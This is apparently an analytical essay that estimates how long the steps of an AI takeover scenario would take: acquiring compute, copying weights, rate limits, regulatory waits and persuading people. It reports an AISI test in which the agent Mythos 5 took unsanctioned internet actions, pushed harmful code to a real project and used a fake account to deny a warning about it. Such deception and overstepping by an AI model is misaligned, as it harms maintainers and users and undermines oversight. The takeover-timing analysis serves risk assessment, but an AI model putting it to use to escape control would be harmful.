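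Speeding up training also doesn't shorten the other steps in a cycle. In the *Athanor* experiment, a typical cycle of training and evaluation took 122 minutes. If training became instant but evaluation still took 26 minutes, the cycle would be at most 4.7 times faster. An AI could shorten evaluation by running the tests on more GPUs or by using fewer questions, but fewer questions would give a less reliable result. More efficient training doesn't reduce the time that tests spend waiting for slow websites or other outside services.

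Many discoveries help AI researchers only after the company has trained a new AI, but simple models of self-improvement assume that the benefit is immediate. Forethought, a research organisation, examined a variant in which each generation of AI has to be retrained from scratch. It concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but wouldn't prevent it, because the AI could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

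A simple example shows how this works. Suppose a leading model takes 90 days to train, and each round of research makes training four times as efficient. The AI wants a model as good as one trained with 1,024 times the computation at today's efficiency. It could keep every run at 90 days and use each gain entirely for a better model, or it could use half of each gain, measured in doublings, to halve the length of the run:

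| | Every run lasts 90 days | Each run lasts half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of research and training | 5 | 10 |
| Total training time | 450 days | About 90 days |
| Length of the last run | 90 days | About 2 hours |
| Total efficiency gain needed | About 1,000 times | About 1 million times |

Shortening the runs saves 360 days of training, but the AI has to find ten fourfold improvements instead of five. If each improvement takes 30 days to find, the whole plan takes 390 days with shorter runs and 600 days without. If each takes 90 days, the plan takes 990 days with shorter runs and 900 without. The two approaches take equally long when each improvement takes 72 days to find.

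This example assumes that each improvement is as easy to find as the last and that a millionfold gain is possible, which both favour the AI. It also assumes that the AI finishes its research before each training run begins, though it could look for the next improvement during the run. Either way, the AI must find each improvement through smaller experiments, so anyone proposing a scenario with very rapid self-improvement needs to explain why that sequence of experiments would also be short.

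## Obtaining compute and working within the limits of online services

An AI would need chips to run hundreds of experiments or thousands of copies of itself, and the wait for them depends on where they come from. Starting a copy on computers the AI already uses can take minutes. Renting more computers can take minutes to months, and building new capacity takes years.

### Computers the AI already runs on

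An AI in its developer's data centre can start another copy of itself as soon as enough chips are free. The program that runs the model has to start up and load the weights, which usually takes minutes for a large model. Faster GPUs barely shorten this. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) compares start-up times for ten models on two GPUs, the L40S and the much more powerful H100. All but one of the start-up stages took about as long on either GPU, because they run mainly on CPUs, and the remaining stage was only 1.2 times faster on the H100.

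Finding unused chips is the harder part. A developer's GPUs are usually busy training models or serving customers, so the AI has to wait for a job to end or take chips from other work. It also depends on the company's staff, who can reassign the chips. An AI that stays inside its developer's data centre avoids the longer waits described below, but it is limited to the capacity it can get there.

### Copying a model

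To run anywhere else, the AI needs a copy of its weights there. The time this takes is the size of the model divided by the *bandwidth*, the amount of data the connection carries each second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Connection speeds are normally in bits, and a byte is 8 bits, so that is 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second:

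16 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

| Bandwidth | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 2.7 minutes |

These are minimum times, because other traffic often shares the connection and the slowest part of the route limits the speed. The rented machines in *Fast end-to-end cloud application cold-start with initscripts* (2026) had network connections of up to 12.5 gigabits a second, which could carry 2 terabytes in 21 minutes. But their connections to storage reached only 10 gigabits a second, so saving the copy would take at least 27 minutes.

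The same calculation can check whether a scenario's timing is plausible. In *AI 2027*, the active part of stealing a leading model takes under two hours. Transferring a 2-terabyte model in that time would require an average speed of at least 2.2 gigabits per second.

Developers can make copying slower. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its most capable models' weights. If such a limit were 10 megabits a second, copying 2 terabytes would take more than two weeks. An estimate that a copy takes minutes is therefore justified only after checking what limits the connection out of the building.

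### Renting on the open market

A small program on a rented cloud service can start in about a second. Cloud companies offer *serverless functions*, programs that they start only when a request arrives. In *Characterizing Serverless Workloads* (2026), the median start took 0.86 seconds at one commercial cloud and 1.29 seconds at another. In a third dataset the median was a hundredth of a second, but the average was about five minutes and the slowest 1% of starts took more than 2.4 hours. With start times like these, a plan that needed all of a thousand programs running would probably be delayed for hours by the slowest ones.

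Starting many machines together can take longer than starting a few, depending on the provider. *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (2025) measured the delay between the start of a job and the moment its program began to run. For machines without GPUs, the delay on Microsoft's cloud was about 50 seconds with 32 machines, 100 with 64, 200 with 128 and over 400 with 256. Other clouds took 10 to 15 seconds at every size. For machines with GPUs, the delay on Microsoft's cloud fell from 43 seconds with 4 machines to 10 with 32.

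Longer waits come from the provider's limits on how much each customer can rent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives each account a *quota*, which caps how much of each resource the customer can use at once. A new account may start with less than the standard quota. Customers can ask for more, but AWS may refuse or grant only part of a request. According to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*, the company usually approves small increases automatically and sends larger ones to its support staff. An increase might take a couple of days. An answer on AWS's help forum, *AWS SageMaker request quota for training job usage*, gives a range of a few hours to a few days.

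An automatic check of an identity document often takes minutes, but a check that a person has to finish can take days. Checking a company can also take days. A business that joins Apple's developer programme needs an identifying number from an outside firm, and Apple tells it to allow up to five business days for a new number and up to two more for the record to reach Apple.

Even an approved customer may find that no GPUs are available. The cheapest GPUs are on *spot* machines, which are spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. *ShuntServe* (2026) checked their availability every hour in one AWS region from 13 to 18 March 2026 and found that the high-end GPUs were often unavailable. Less powerful types were often available at those times, so a customer that could use a mixture would wait less.

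The availability of one machine is a poor predictor of the availability of many. In a 24-hour experiment in *KubePACS* (2026), researchers requested 50 spot machines at a time in four AWS regions. Requests for machine types that AWS rated as highly available for a single machine often yielded fewer than 10. Requests for types rated as highly available for 50 machines did much better.

A customer that fails to get a machine may fail again if it asks a minute later. *SkyNomad* (2026) describes a system that checks for spot GPUs in each region only every two hours, because its designers saw little change in availability over shorter periods. If the AI can move its work to another region, looking there can be quicker than waiting.

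Customers can avoid some of this uncertainty by booking ahead. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* describes reservations of GPU machines that can be made up to eight weeks ahead and last up to 182 days. One reservation covers at most 64 machines, or 512 GPUs according to AWS, and a customer can hold up to 256 machines across several reservations. At eight GPUs each, those 256 machines have 2,048 GPUs, about a fifth of the 10,000 that Clymer's U3 gathers.

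Suppose an AI needs 500 GPUs and has enough money. Its quota review takes two days, and the first available reservation begins ten days after that. Copying the model takes 27 minutes and starting it takes another 10. The whole step lasts just over 12 days, and copying and starting the model make up about 0.2% of it.

### When there is nothing left to rent

The wait for rented GPUs can change greatly within a year. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the delay for renting hundreds or a few thousand GPUs at roughly zero. Google's cloud, for example, required six hours to three days' notice for a reservation.

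By early 2026, renting GPUs at short notice had become difficult. The monthly records in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* list on-demand GPUs, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, as sold out from February to April. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a search for just 64 H100s or similar GPUs in which half of the providers had none left. Customers had also booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September, so a new customer in March might have had to wait about five months.

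Then demand weakened or supply caught up. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply late in 2026. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* said that some startups had rented more servers than they could use and were quietly offloading the excess. An AI looking for a few hundred GPUs in December 2026 would probably find them much sooner than in March.

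An analyst should therefore give the wait for GPUs a wide range, perhaps from a day to five months, unless the scenario describes the market. Even this range may be too narrow if AI progress is very fast, because more people will want GPUs as AI becomes more useful, and the takeover AI may have to compete with them.

Money can also be the main limit on obtaining compute. SemiAnalysis found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the higher price, renting 10,000 of them costs about $17 million a month. If an AI has to earn that money first, the estimate should include the time this takes, which may be longer than the wait for the GPUs.

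### Capacity that someone has to build

Providers rent out large clusters mostly under long contracts. According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies dominate the market for contracts of four to five years, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 or more of Nvidia's recent GPUs. The customer and the provider have to negotiate such a contract, and the provider often has to install the machines before the customer can use them.

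Buying tens of thousands of GPUs instead takes about half a year, according to Epoch AI. Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. The "few months" in Clymer's story therefore looks reasonable for a purchase, if U3 already has the money and somewhere to put the hardware.

Beyond that, the buyer needs a new building. Epoch AI estimates that building a data centre with hundreds of thousands of GPUs takes one to two years. Its fastest example is xAI's Colossus, which had over 100,000 H100s and took 122 days, partly because xAI put it in an existing factory.

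The largest AI data centers use a gigawatt of power or more, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. xAI planned to bring its second site to that size in 12 months, the fastest of five such projects that Quartz (2026) describes. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's records, puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years. After the roof is finished, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days for workers to fit out the building and install and connect the machines.

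Getting power for a new data center can take longer than building it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives an average wait of four years for power in the United States, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the shell. The two can overlap if the developer applies for power early, and some companies generate their own.

Planned dates for data centres are often too optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reports that satellite images showed signs of delay at 40% of the AI data centres that one firm examined in 2026. A 1.4-gigawatt campus in Texas was due in the second half of the year, but in early April only one of its ten building plots showed any construction. The companies involved denied being behind schedule.

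Customers can sometimes use part of a data center before the whole site is finished. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the first part of Microsoft's Fairwater site would open in March 2026 and the rest by September 2027. A plan that needs only part of the site's capacity could start a year and a half earlier than one that needs all of it.

| Compute sought | Rough wait | What takes the time |
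|---|---|---|
| A small serverless function | About a second | Starting the software |
| More machines than the account's quota allows | Hours to days | The provider's review |
| Hundreds of rented GPUs | A day to five months | Finding free capacity |
| Tens of thousands of purchased GPUs | About half a year | Negotiation and delivery |
| A data centre for hundreds of thousands of GPUs | 1–2 years | Construction |
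| A site of a gigawatt or more | 1–4 years | Construction and power |
| A new factory for advanced chips | 4–5 years | Construction and equipment |

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute takes about one extra year, though it considers a much shorter delay plausible. At that rate, a thousandfold increase could add about three years, however quickly the AI places its orders. The rule describes investment in new capacity, so it doesn't apply to a small rented cluster.

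If the AI only orders computing capacity online and other people build it, the order is still a digital step, but the wait is very long. Faster construction would shorten it, and robots might eventually help.

### Rate limits

Once an AI has enough compute, it may still depend on services with rate limits. Such a service typically counts an account's requests over a fixed period, such as an hour. When the count reaches the limit, the service refuses further requests until the next period begins. Other services refill the allowance gradually, but the long-run pace is the same:

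minimum duration ≈ number of requests ÷ requests allowed per hour

GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, limits signed-in users of its standard programming interface to 5,000 requests an hour. An AI that needed to make a million requests through one account would take just over eight days. GitHub allows some applications for large business customers 15,000 requests an hour, which would cut the time to under three days.

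The time needed also depends on the type of request. GitHub generally limits requests that create content, such as comments, to 500 an hour, so posting 10,000 comments would take about 20 hours. Reading 10,000 items one at a time could take just over an hour, because the AI could use one hour's allowance immediately and the next as soon as it became available.

Many digital steps never reach a service's rate limit. The AI can send GitHub a few thousand requests within the limit for a single hour, so it waits only for the replies. A service may also offer its data as one large file, which replaces a million separate requests. Whether the limit matters depends on how many requests a step needs, so the scenario's author has to give that number.

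A rate limit can also restrict how much the AI thinks, if it runs on a commercial service instead of its own chips. Suppose the service lets an account generate 2 million tokens a minute. A copy writing 750 tokens a second uses 45,000 a minute, so the account can run about 44 copies. If each copy wrote ten times more slowly, it could run 444. The total amount of thinking would be the same, so faster copies would help only with work that couldn't be divided among them.

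Using stolen compute credits can take far longer than getting access to them, even when no limit is known to have slowed their use. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a credential for one of its accounts with an AI company in March 2026 and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks, an average of roughly $29,000 a day. The same amount would have rented 10,000 H100s for about a day at that month's contract price. METR's account doesn't establish what set the pace, so three weeks isn't necessarily the minimum. But a scenario that ends this step at access would leave out nearly all of the time it takes.

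### Waits fixed by rule

Some services publish how long a step takes, so these waits are easier to estimate than most. The delay may be *technical*, meaning that the system as designed can't finish sooner, or a *deliberate safeguard* that leaves time to catch mistakes, fraud or harm.

| Step | Published or usual duration | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard US bank transfer | 1–2 business days | Technical |
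| Instant transfer in euros | 10 seconds | Technical |
| UK payment that a bank suspects is fraudulent | Up to 72 hours extra | Safeguard |
| Bitcoin payment, six confirmations | About an hour | Both |
| Apple app review | Under 24 hours for 90% of submissions | Safeguard |
| Google Play app review | Up to 7 days, or longer in exceptional cases | Safeguard |
| Testing before a new personal account can publish on Google Play | 14 days | Safeguard |
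| Move from Debian's "unstable" to its "testing" collection | Usually 2, 5 or 10 days | Safeguard |
| Adopting a new npm package under Renovate's recommended settings | 3 days | Safeguard |

Standard bank transfers in the United States are slow because banks exchange them in batches on business days, so a payment sent on a Friday evening may not arrive until Tuesday. Instant systems have removed this delay for many customers, depending on the banks and countries involved. The Federal Reserve's FedNow service settles payments within seconds at any hour, and European Union law requires banks in the euro area to offer transfers that arrive within 10 seconds. A bank can still hold a payment that looks suspicious.

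Bitcoin records payments in groups called *blocks*, and its technical design produces a new block about every 10 minutes on average. Each later block makes a payment harder to reverse, so people who receive large sums often wait for six as a safeguard. More computing power shortens the wait only temporarily, because the network makes the necessary calculation harder when blocks arrive too quickly. The time between blocks also varies by chance, and about 5% of blocks take more than half an hour. Many other blockchains are faster.

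App stores review software before the public can download it. If a store rejects an app, the developer has to correct it and wait for another review, so three rejections could turn a one-day wait into four days. An AI that got everything right the first time would save three of those days. A better app would not shorten Google's 14-day testing period, because at least 12 people have to test the app throughout it.

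Software registries such as npm and PyPI, which host JavaScript and Python packages, generally publish a new release within moments, but users then take time to decide whether to adopt it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, normally keeps a new release in its "unstable" collection for several days before moving it to "testing", so that people can report problems. Renovate, a program that proposes updates to a project's packages, has a recommended wait of three days for new npm releases.

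Waiting even a short time before installing a new package can protect users from harmful code. Willison (2026) describes a harmful package on PyPI. Automated scanners got it removed about an hour after its release, but 15 computers had run it by then. A user who waited three days would not have installed it.

Such delays add up when projects depend on one another. If an improvement has to pass through three projects in turn, and each waits three days before adopting the previous one's release, the improvement takes at least nine days to reach the end of the chain. But many users set no delay, so the three-day wait doesn't apply to everyone.

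Technical delays tend to shrink as systems improve, as they have for bank transfers. Deliberate delays depend on what people fear, so they could grow even as computers get faster. If AI made fraud or harmful software more common, for example, banks and software users might choose to wait longer. Better automatic checks could instead make long waits unnecessary.

### A waiting period before AI improves AI

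A deliberate wait could also slow the self-improvement that many takeover scenarios depend on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal "speed limits" on AI systems that help build their successors. A company with a much more capable model would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one. A government agency could extend this period.

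Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new leading model in this way, and may lengthen this period later. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much these waits would slow AI progress. In the median simulation, applying the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay these by about two and four weeks, respectively.

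The six-week delay to pretraining would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues while the training run waits, so most of the six weeks don't delay those capabilities. Anthropic's waiting period is only 14 days, but it comes between a new model and the research that model would speed up, and it recurs with each later model.

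All these figures come from a model of AI progress with very uncertain inputs, and they assume that companies obey the rule. A waiting period can hold back an AI that improves itself through its developer's ordinary research, but it wouldn't constrain one that had already escaped the developer's control. The time needed to obtain enough compute would matter more for that AI.

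## Waiting for other people and organisations to act

A person who has to approve something may be asleep, on holiday or busy, so the wait depends on their attention, working hours and procedures. A service's limit of 5,000 requests an hour, by contrast, is the same at any time of day. Waiting for a person is also the only kind of wait that a good argument might shorten.

The same organisation can act very slowly or very quickly. In October 2026, word leaked of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and the PHP team released fixes the next day. But Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the problem two years earlier. The team had been preparing an announcement before the leak, so it didn't write the fixes in a day. Even so, urgency probably explains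 much of the difference between two years and one day.

An analyst can divide a counterparty's delay into four parts:

wait = time to notice + time in the queue + time to decide and act + any fixed procedure

Working hours affect the first three. Suppose an office is open from nine to five, Monday to Friday. A request sent at a random time has a 76% chance of arriving when the office is closed, and waits about 15 hours on average before anyone could start on it. An AI can avoid this wait by writing when the office opens, or by finding an open office in another time zone. But if it needs three replies in a row and each takes the office four working hours, the last reply to a series of requests begun at nine on Monday arrives at one on Tuesday.

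### Replies

Most people who answer an email do so quickly. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti et al., 2015) studied about two million Yahoo email users and found that half of replies came within 47 minutes and about 90% within a day. The most common reply time was two minutes. However, the study covered only people who wrote to each other repeatedly, and counted only messages that got a reply. Someone emailing a stranger would probably wait longer, and might never get a reply.

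People respond to deceptive messages even faster, if they respond at all. In training exercises described in Verizon's 2024 breach report, the median person who clicked on a link did so 21 seconds after opening the email, and those who then entered their details took another 28 seconds. These times exclude the wait for the person to open the email, which could last overnight.

The median reply time is a poor estimate of the wait when many people never respond. If only 30% of recipients reply, the median is calculated from those replies alone and leaves out the 70% of requests that are never answered. For each request, an analyst should therefore record both the chance of getting a response and how long it takes if it comes.

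### One particular person or any of thousands

A step that any of thousands of people could complete is much faster than one that needs a particular person. Suppose each person has a chance q of doing what the AI wants within a day, and they decide independently. If the AI asks n people, the chance that at least one does it is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, the chance rises quickly with the number of people:

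| People asked | Chance that at least one acts within a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

The AI should expect to wait less than a day if any of a thousand sellers would do, but asking other people doesn't help when only one official can grant permission. Estimating a particular person's response time from the quickest response among many people will make the plan look far too fast.

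A step that needs everyone in a group to agree takes longer as the group grows. If each person independently has a 90% chance of replying within a day, the chance that all of them do is 73% for three people, 59% for five and 35% for ten. The step can't finish until the last person replies, so the slow tail of reply times matters more than the median.

Asking more people raises the chance that someone notices something wrong. If each of a hundred recipients has a 1% chance of recognising a deception and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, assuming they decide independently. Their decisions may not be independent, because one public warning can change everyone else's answer.

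### Decisions and formal approval

Proposed changes to shared software often get an answer within days. Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014) found that the GitHub projects they studied dealt with about 30% of proposed changes within an hour, 60% within a day and 80% within four days. At Google, where reviewing colleagues' code is part of the job, the median review took less than four hours, according to Sadowski and colleagues (2018). These figures come from active projects, and a volunteer who has stopped maintaining a program may never answer.

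Hiring takes longer because several people usually read applications, hold interviews and agree on a candidate. In a 2016 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, filling a job took about six weeks on average. If the new employee then waits a month for the first salary, the money arrives after about ten weeks. Clymer's U3 earns part of its money from remote jobs, so "a few months" for gathering compute would be reasonable if U3 depended on salaried work. But freelance work can start and pay within days, and U3 could apply for thousands of jobs at once.

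Several departments at a large company may also have to check a new supplier. If purchasing, legal and security staff each need five working days and must act in turn, approval takes three weeks. The company could cut this to one week by letting the departments work at the same time.

### XZ Utils: more than two years of building trust

XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project, and then released a version with harmful code hidden in it. The programmer Russ Cox has published a detailed timeline, from which these dates come:

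| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first small contribution |
| February 2022 | The maintainer accepts a contribution from Jia Tan |
| April–June 2022 | Other accounts, probably fake, complain that the project is moving too slowly |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes to the project directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 24 February 2024 | A release contains the harmful code |
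| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, makes the discovery public |

Jia Tan took about 28 months to get from the first contribution to the harmful release. The first 14 months went on gaining the ability to change the project directly. The other 14 may have gone on preparing the code, gaining more trust or waiting for a good moment. The wait for access should count as forced, but we can't tell how much of the remaining time was chosen.

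People then had to install the new version. Debian added it to its "unstable" collection two days after the release and to "testing" eight days later. Freund issued his warning 34 days after the release, before the harmful version had reached the stable versions that most servers use. The time other people took to adopt the release therefore gave Freund time to find the problem.

This is one attempt, made by people, and it failed in the end. An AI with many copies could try to build trust in many projects at once, and might gain access to one within weeks. But the project would have to be widely used, and such projects are more likely to have several maintainers or stricter rules.

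### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

In July 2026, an AI agent tried something similar over hours instead of years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks and had left the agents' internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

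In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was connected to the exercise, and proposed a change to it containing harmful code. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, the agent expected a computer in the simulated network to install the change automatically. The agent could write the proposal quickly, but the project's maintainer then had to accept the change and publish a new release before the computer could install it.

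Someone else intervened first, whom Reuters (2026) identifies as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to. Demir warned publicly that the change was harmful. The agent denied it through two accounts, one posing as an independent engineer, and Demir began to doubt the accusation. After checking with Anthropic's Claude chatbot, Demir stood by the warning. The project's creator eventually agreed and rejected the change.

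The run lasted 34.5 hours. Willison (2026) describes a timeline of the run that includes both the agent's proposal and Demir's warning, so the warning came less than a day and a half after the proposal. The 34.5 hours is the time the agent worked, however, not the time the maintainer took to decide. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent continued until it reached its token limit.

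The agent also emailed the project's maintainers and sent five file transfers, but AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened the files. Requests like this have no known response time, and leaving them out of an average would make people seem quicker to respond than they are.

In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a further investigation of why the model behaved this way. The researchers let Mythos 5 and other models continue from points in the original run. A simulator supplied the results of their actions, so no real person had to respond. These experiments measure what the models would choose to do, but not how long people would have taken to respond. An exchange that would take days with real people may appear to take minutes in such a simulation.

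AISI took up to three days to notice the unsanctioned activity, which began on 25 July, but people stopped the runs quickly once they knew. AISI's monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and all the runs had ended within an hour.

Gooding contrasts this incident with a separate Anthropic test, in which Mythos 5 published a harmful package directly on PyPI. Fifteen computers ran the package within about an hour. The model's thinking speed was roughly the same in both cases, but it got a harmful package onto other people's computers only when it didn't need a maintainer's approval.

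### Installing updates

Installing a software update is usually routine and needs no persuasion, yet it can take months. The US government keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are already using. Verizon's 2024 breach report found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on that list, and that about 8% remained unfixed after a year. Organisations often test an update before installing it, and some don't know which of their computers need it.

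Large providers can move much faster, because one decision updates many machines. In spring 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers. According to webhosting.today (2026), the number of internet addresses that had probably been compromised fell from 44,000 on 30 April to 3,540 on 3 May and about 2,000 on 4 May, as major providers finished updating. The halving time rose from about 20 hours to about 29. These figures are a rough guide to how quickly people installed the update, because a server also leaves the count if its owner cleans it or takes it offline.

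The PHP fixes of October 2026 allow a closer comparison with attackers, who didn't wait for the official announcement:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Date of the earliest attack attempt that Amazon identified |
| 20 October | A description of the flaws leaks |
| 20 October, 21:57 | A suspicious request reaches one security firm's decoy servers |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the fixes |
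| 21 October, 16:21 | A different type of attempt reaches the decoys |

The scheduled time and Amazon's finding come from quotations collected in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The decoy records come from OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), which counted only nine source addresses over about 48 hours. The decoys couldn't be broken into, so these records show how soon people tried, but not how soon they could have succeeded.

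Some defenders were also fast. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes how one operator secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours, helped by an existing list of which servers ran which version and by tools that could update them automatically. A skilled researcher took roughly as long, about 19 hours, to break into an unpatched server set up as a challenge with a prize of $2,000 in Bitcoin.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. The PHP team no longer supported version 8.1 or older, and for three of those versions it published only the source code for a minimal fix. The owner of a server running one of those three had to build the fix, get a built copy from someone else, or move to a newer version and check that the website still worked.

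Owners could also protect an unpatched website by taking it offline, which takes minutes and was the official advice until the fixes came out. A scenario in which every unpatched server stays open to attack would therefore overstate an attacker's opportunities.

Attackers tried many servers, but it isn't clear how many they got into. Arghire reports that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out. The headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests that few large-scale attacks had succeeded by late October. Both can be true if most attempts failed. A week after the fixes, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government.

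By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether people had overreacted. The alarm probably made owners update sooner than usual, so the PHP case is a poor guide to how quickly people install ordinary updates.

WordPress, a program for building websites, had a similar emergency in July 2026. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes after the fix came out. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) dates the first probing to 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear attack attempt to 13 minutes later. The fix came out on a Friday, so many of the people responsible for websites had already left work. Jong (2026) reports in *Ninety minutes* that one security company blocked more than 65,000 attempts in the following days.

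The 90 minutes is the time taken by the fastest of many attackers, while the 55 days is the middle value for a large group of flaws and organisations. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that attackers are hundreds of times faster than defenders. The fastest defenders also finish within hours, and the slowest attackers may never succeed.

How the speed of other people's updates affects the timeline depends on the step. If an AI could use any unpatched server, it would hardly have to wait, because slow owners would leave many servers unpatched for months. If it needed to enter one well-run organisation, it might have only a few hours before the organisation installed the update. If its plan depended on other people installing new software, as the agent's did in the AISI test, their slowness would delay it.

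### When nobody else has to act

Once intruders are inside a network, they often don't need anyone's permission to continue. The security company CrowdStrike measures *breakout time*, which is how long an intruder takes to reach another machine in a network after first getting in. In its *2026 Global Threat Report*, the average for criminal groups in 2025 was 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest case took 27 seconds.

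Much of that average is probably thinking time or time that better tools could save, because the fastest case took 27 seconds, about 64 times quicker. But networks differ, so an intruder couldn't necessarily move that fast in every one. The average also leaves out the time intruders took to get in, which may have included waiting for someone to open a message or leave a server unpatched.

The AI doesn't have to wait for defenders, but they can end such a step early, so their reaction time limits how long it has to finish. AISI needed about an hour from the alert to stop its runaway tests. A criminal group with the average breakout time would have reached a second machine by then, even if the alert had come the moment the group got in. An automatic system that cut off the first machine within seconds could stop all but the very fastest attackers.

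### How much time persuasion could save

A very persuasive AI could shorten parts of some waits for other people and organisations. Suppose an approval takes five working days: three in a queue, one for the decision and one for answering follow-up questions. If the AI's first message is so clear and convincing that the person decides at once and asks nothing, the approval still takes three days, which is about 1.7 times faster. To save more time, the AI has to get the person to look at the request sooner.

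An AI might shorten a wait by making its request seem urgent or valuable. The two-year and one-day responses to the PHP flaws suggest how much urgency can matter. It could also find someone else with a shorter queue, or change the plan so it needs fewer approvals. An analyst should count these gains as shorter waits rather than faster thinking.

Pressure can also backfire. In the AISI test, the agent's second account made Demir hesitate, but the dispute also drew close public scrutiny to the proposed change. In the XZ Utils case, by contrast, the maintainer gave Jia Tan a larger role after months of complaints from other accounts, although Jia Tan had also contributed useful work throughout. Neither case shows how well a much more capable AI would do.

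People also expect a certain pace. The AISI agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting one of its comments, to make it seem more believable. An AI that pretends to be a person may have to add many such pauses, and much longer ones if it also has to appear to sleep and take weekends off. An AI that operates openly as an AI could answer at once, if people were willing to deal with it.

Even a very persuasive AI has to wait while a person sleeps. An organisation with staff in several time zones can respond at any hour, so the wait depends on whether the AI needs a particular employee or anyone on duty. Delays set by formal rules are harder to shorten, because an official who wants to help may still have no power to skip a 30-day notice period or sign on a colleague's behalf. A senior person might be able to waive the rule, but then the AI has to wait for that person.

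Clymer's U3 takes "months" to spread into national data centres. Jia Tan needed 14 months to get access to XZ Utils, which might suggest that this is too fast. Officials who feared falling behind a rival country would have a reason to hurry, though, and a useful AI could show its value every day instead of once every few weeks. However, a government would probably involve many more people in the decision than a volunteer project with one maintainer. The available cases don't show whether "months" is right, so an analyst should try a range from a few weeks to more than a year.

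These waits could also shrink if organisations let AI systems answer their messages, review code and approve purchases. Demir already used one to check the suspicious change. An automated reviewer can reply in seconds at any hour, so much of the time now spent waiting for other parties would become computing time. But if the plan needed an important decision from an organisation that keeps a person in charge of such decisions, the AI would still have to wait for that person, however quickly other organisations replied.

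## Adding up the plan and finding the share that runs at world speed

A plan usually combines several kinds of wait, and how long it takes depends on which steps have to follow one another. The plan below is invented, with hours chosen for easy arithmetic. At k = 1, the AI thinks as fast as a human expert who never rests.

| Step | Thinking at k = 1 | Waiting | Whole step at k = 1 | Whole step at k = 100 |
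|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: design | 200 hours | 0 | 200 hours | 2 hours |
| B: software | 300 hours | 40 hours | 340 hours | 43 hours |
| C: compute | 20 hours | 120 hours | 140 hours | 120.2 hours |
| D: fine-tuning | 30 hours | 100 hours | 130 hours | 100.3 hours |
| E: counterparties | 50 hours | 240 hours | 290 hours | 240.5 hours |
| Total | 600 hours | 500 hours | 1,100 hours | 506 hours |

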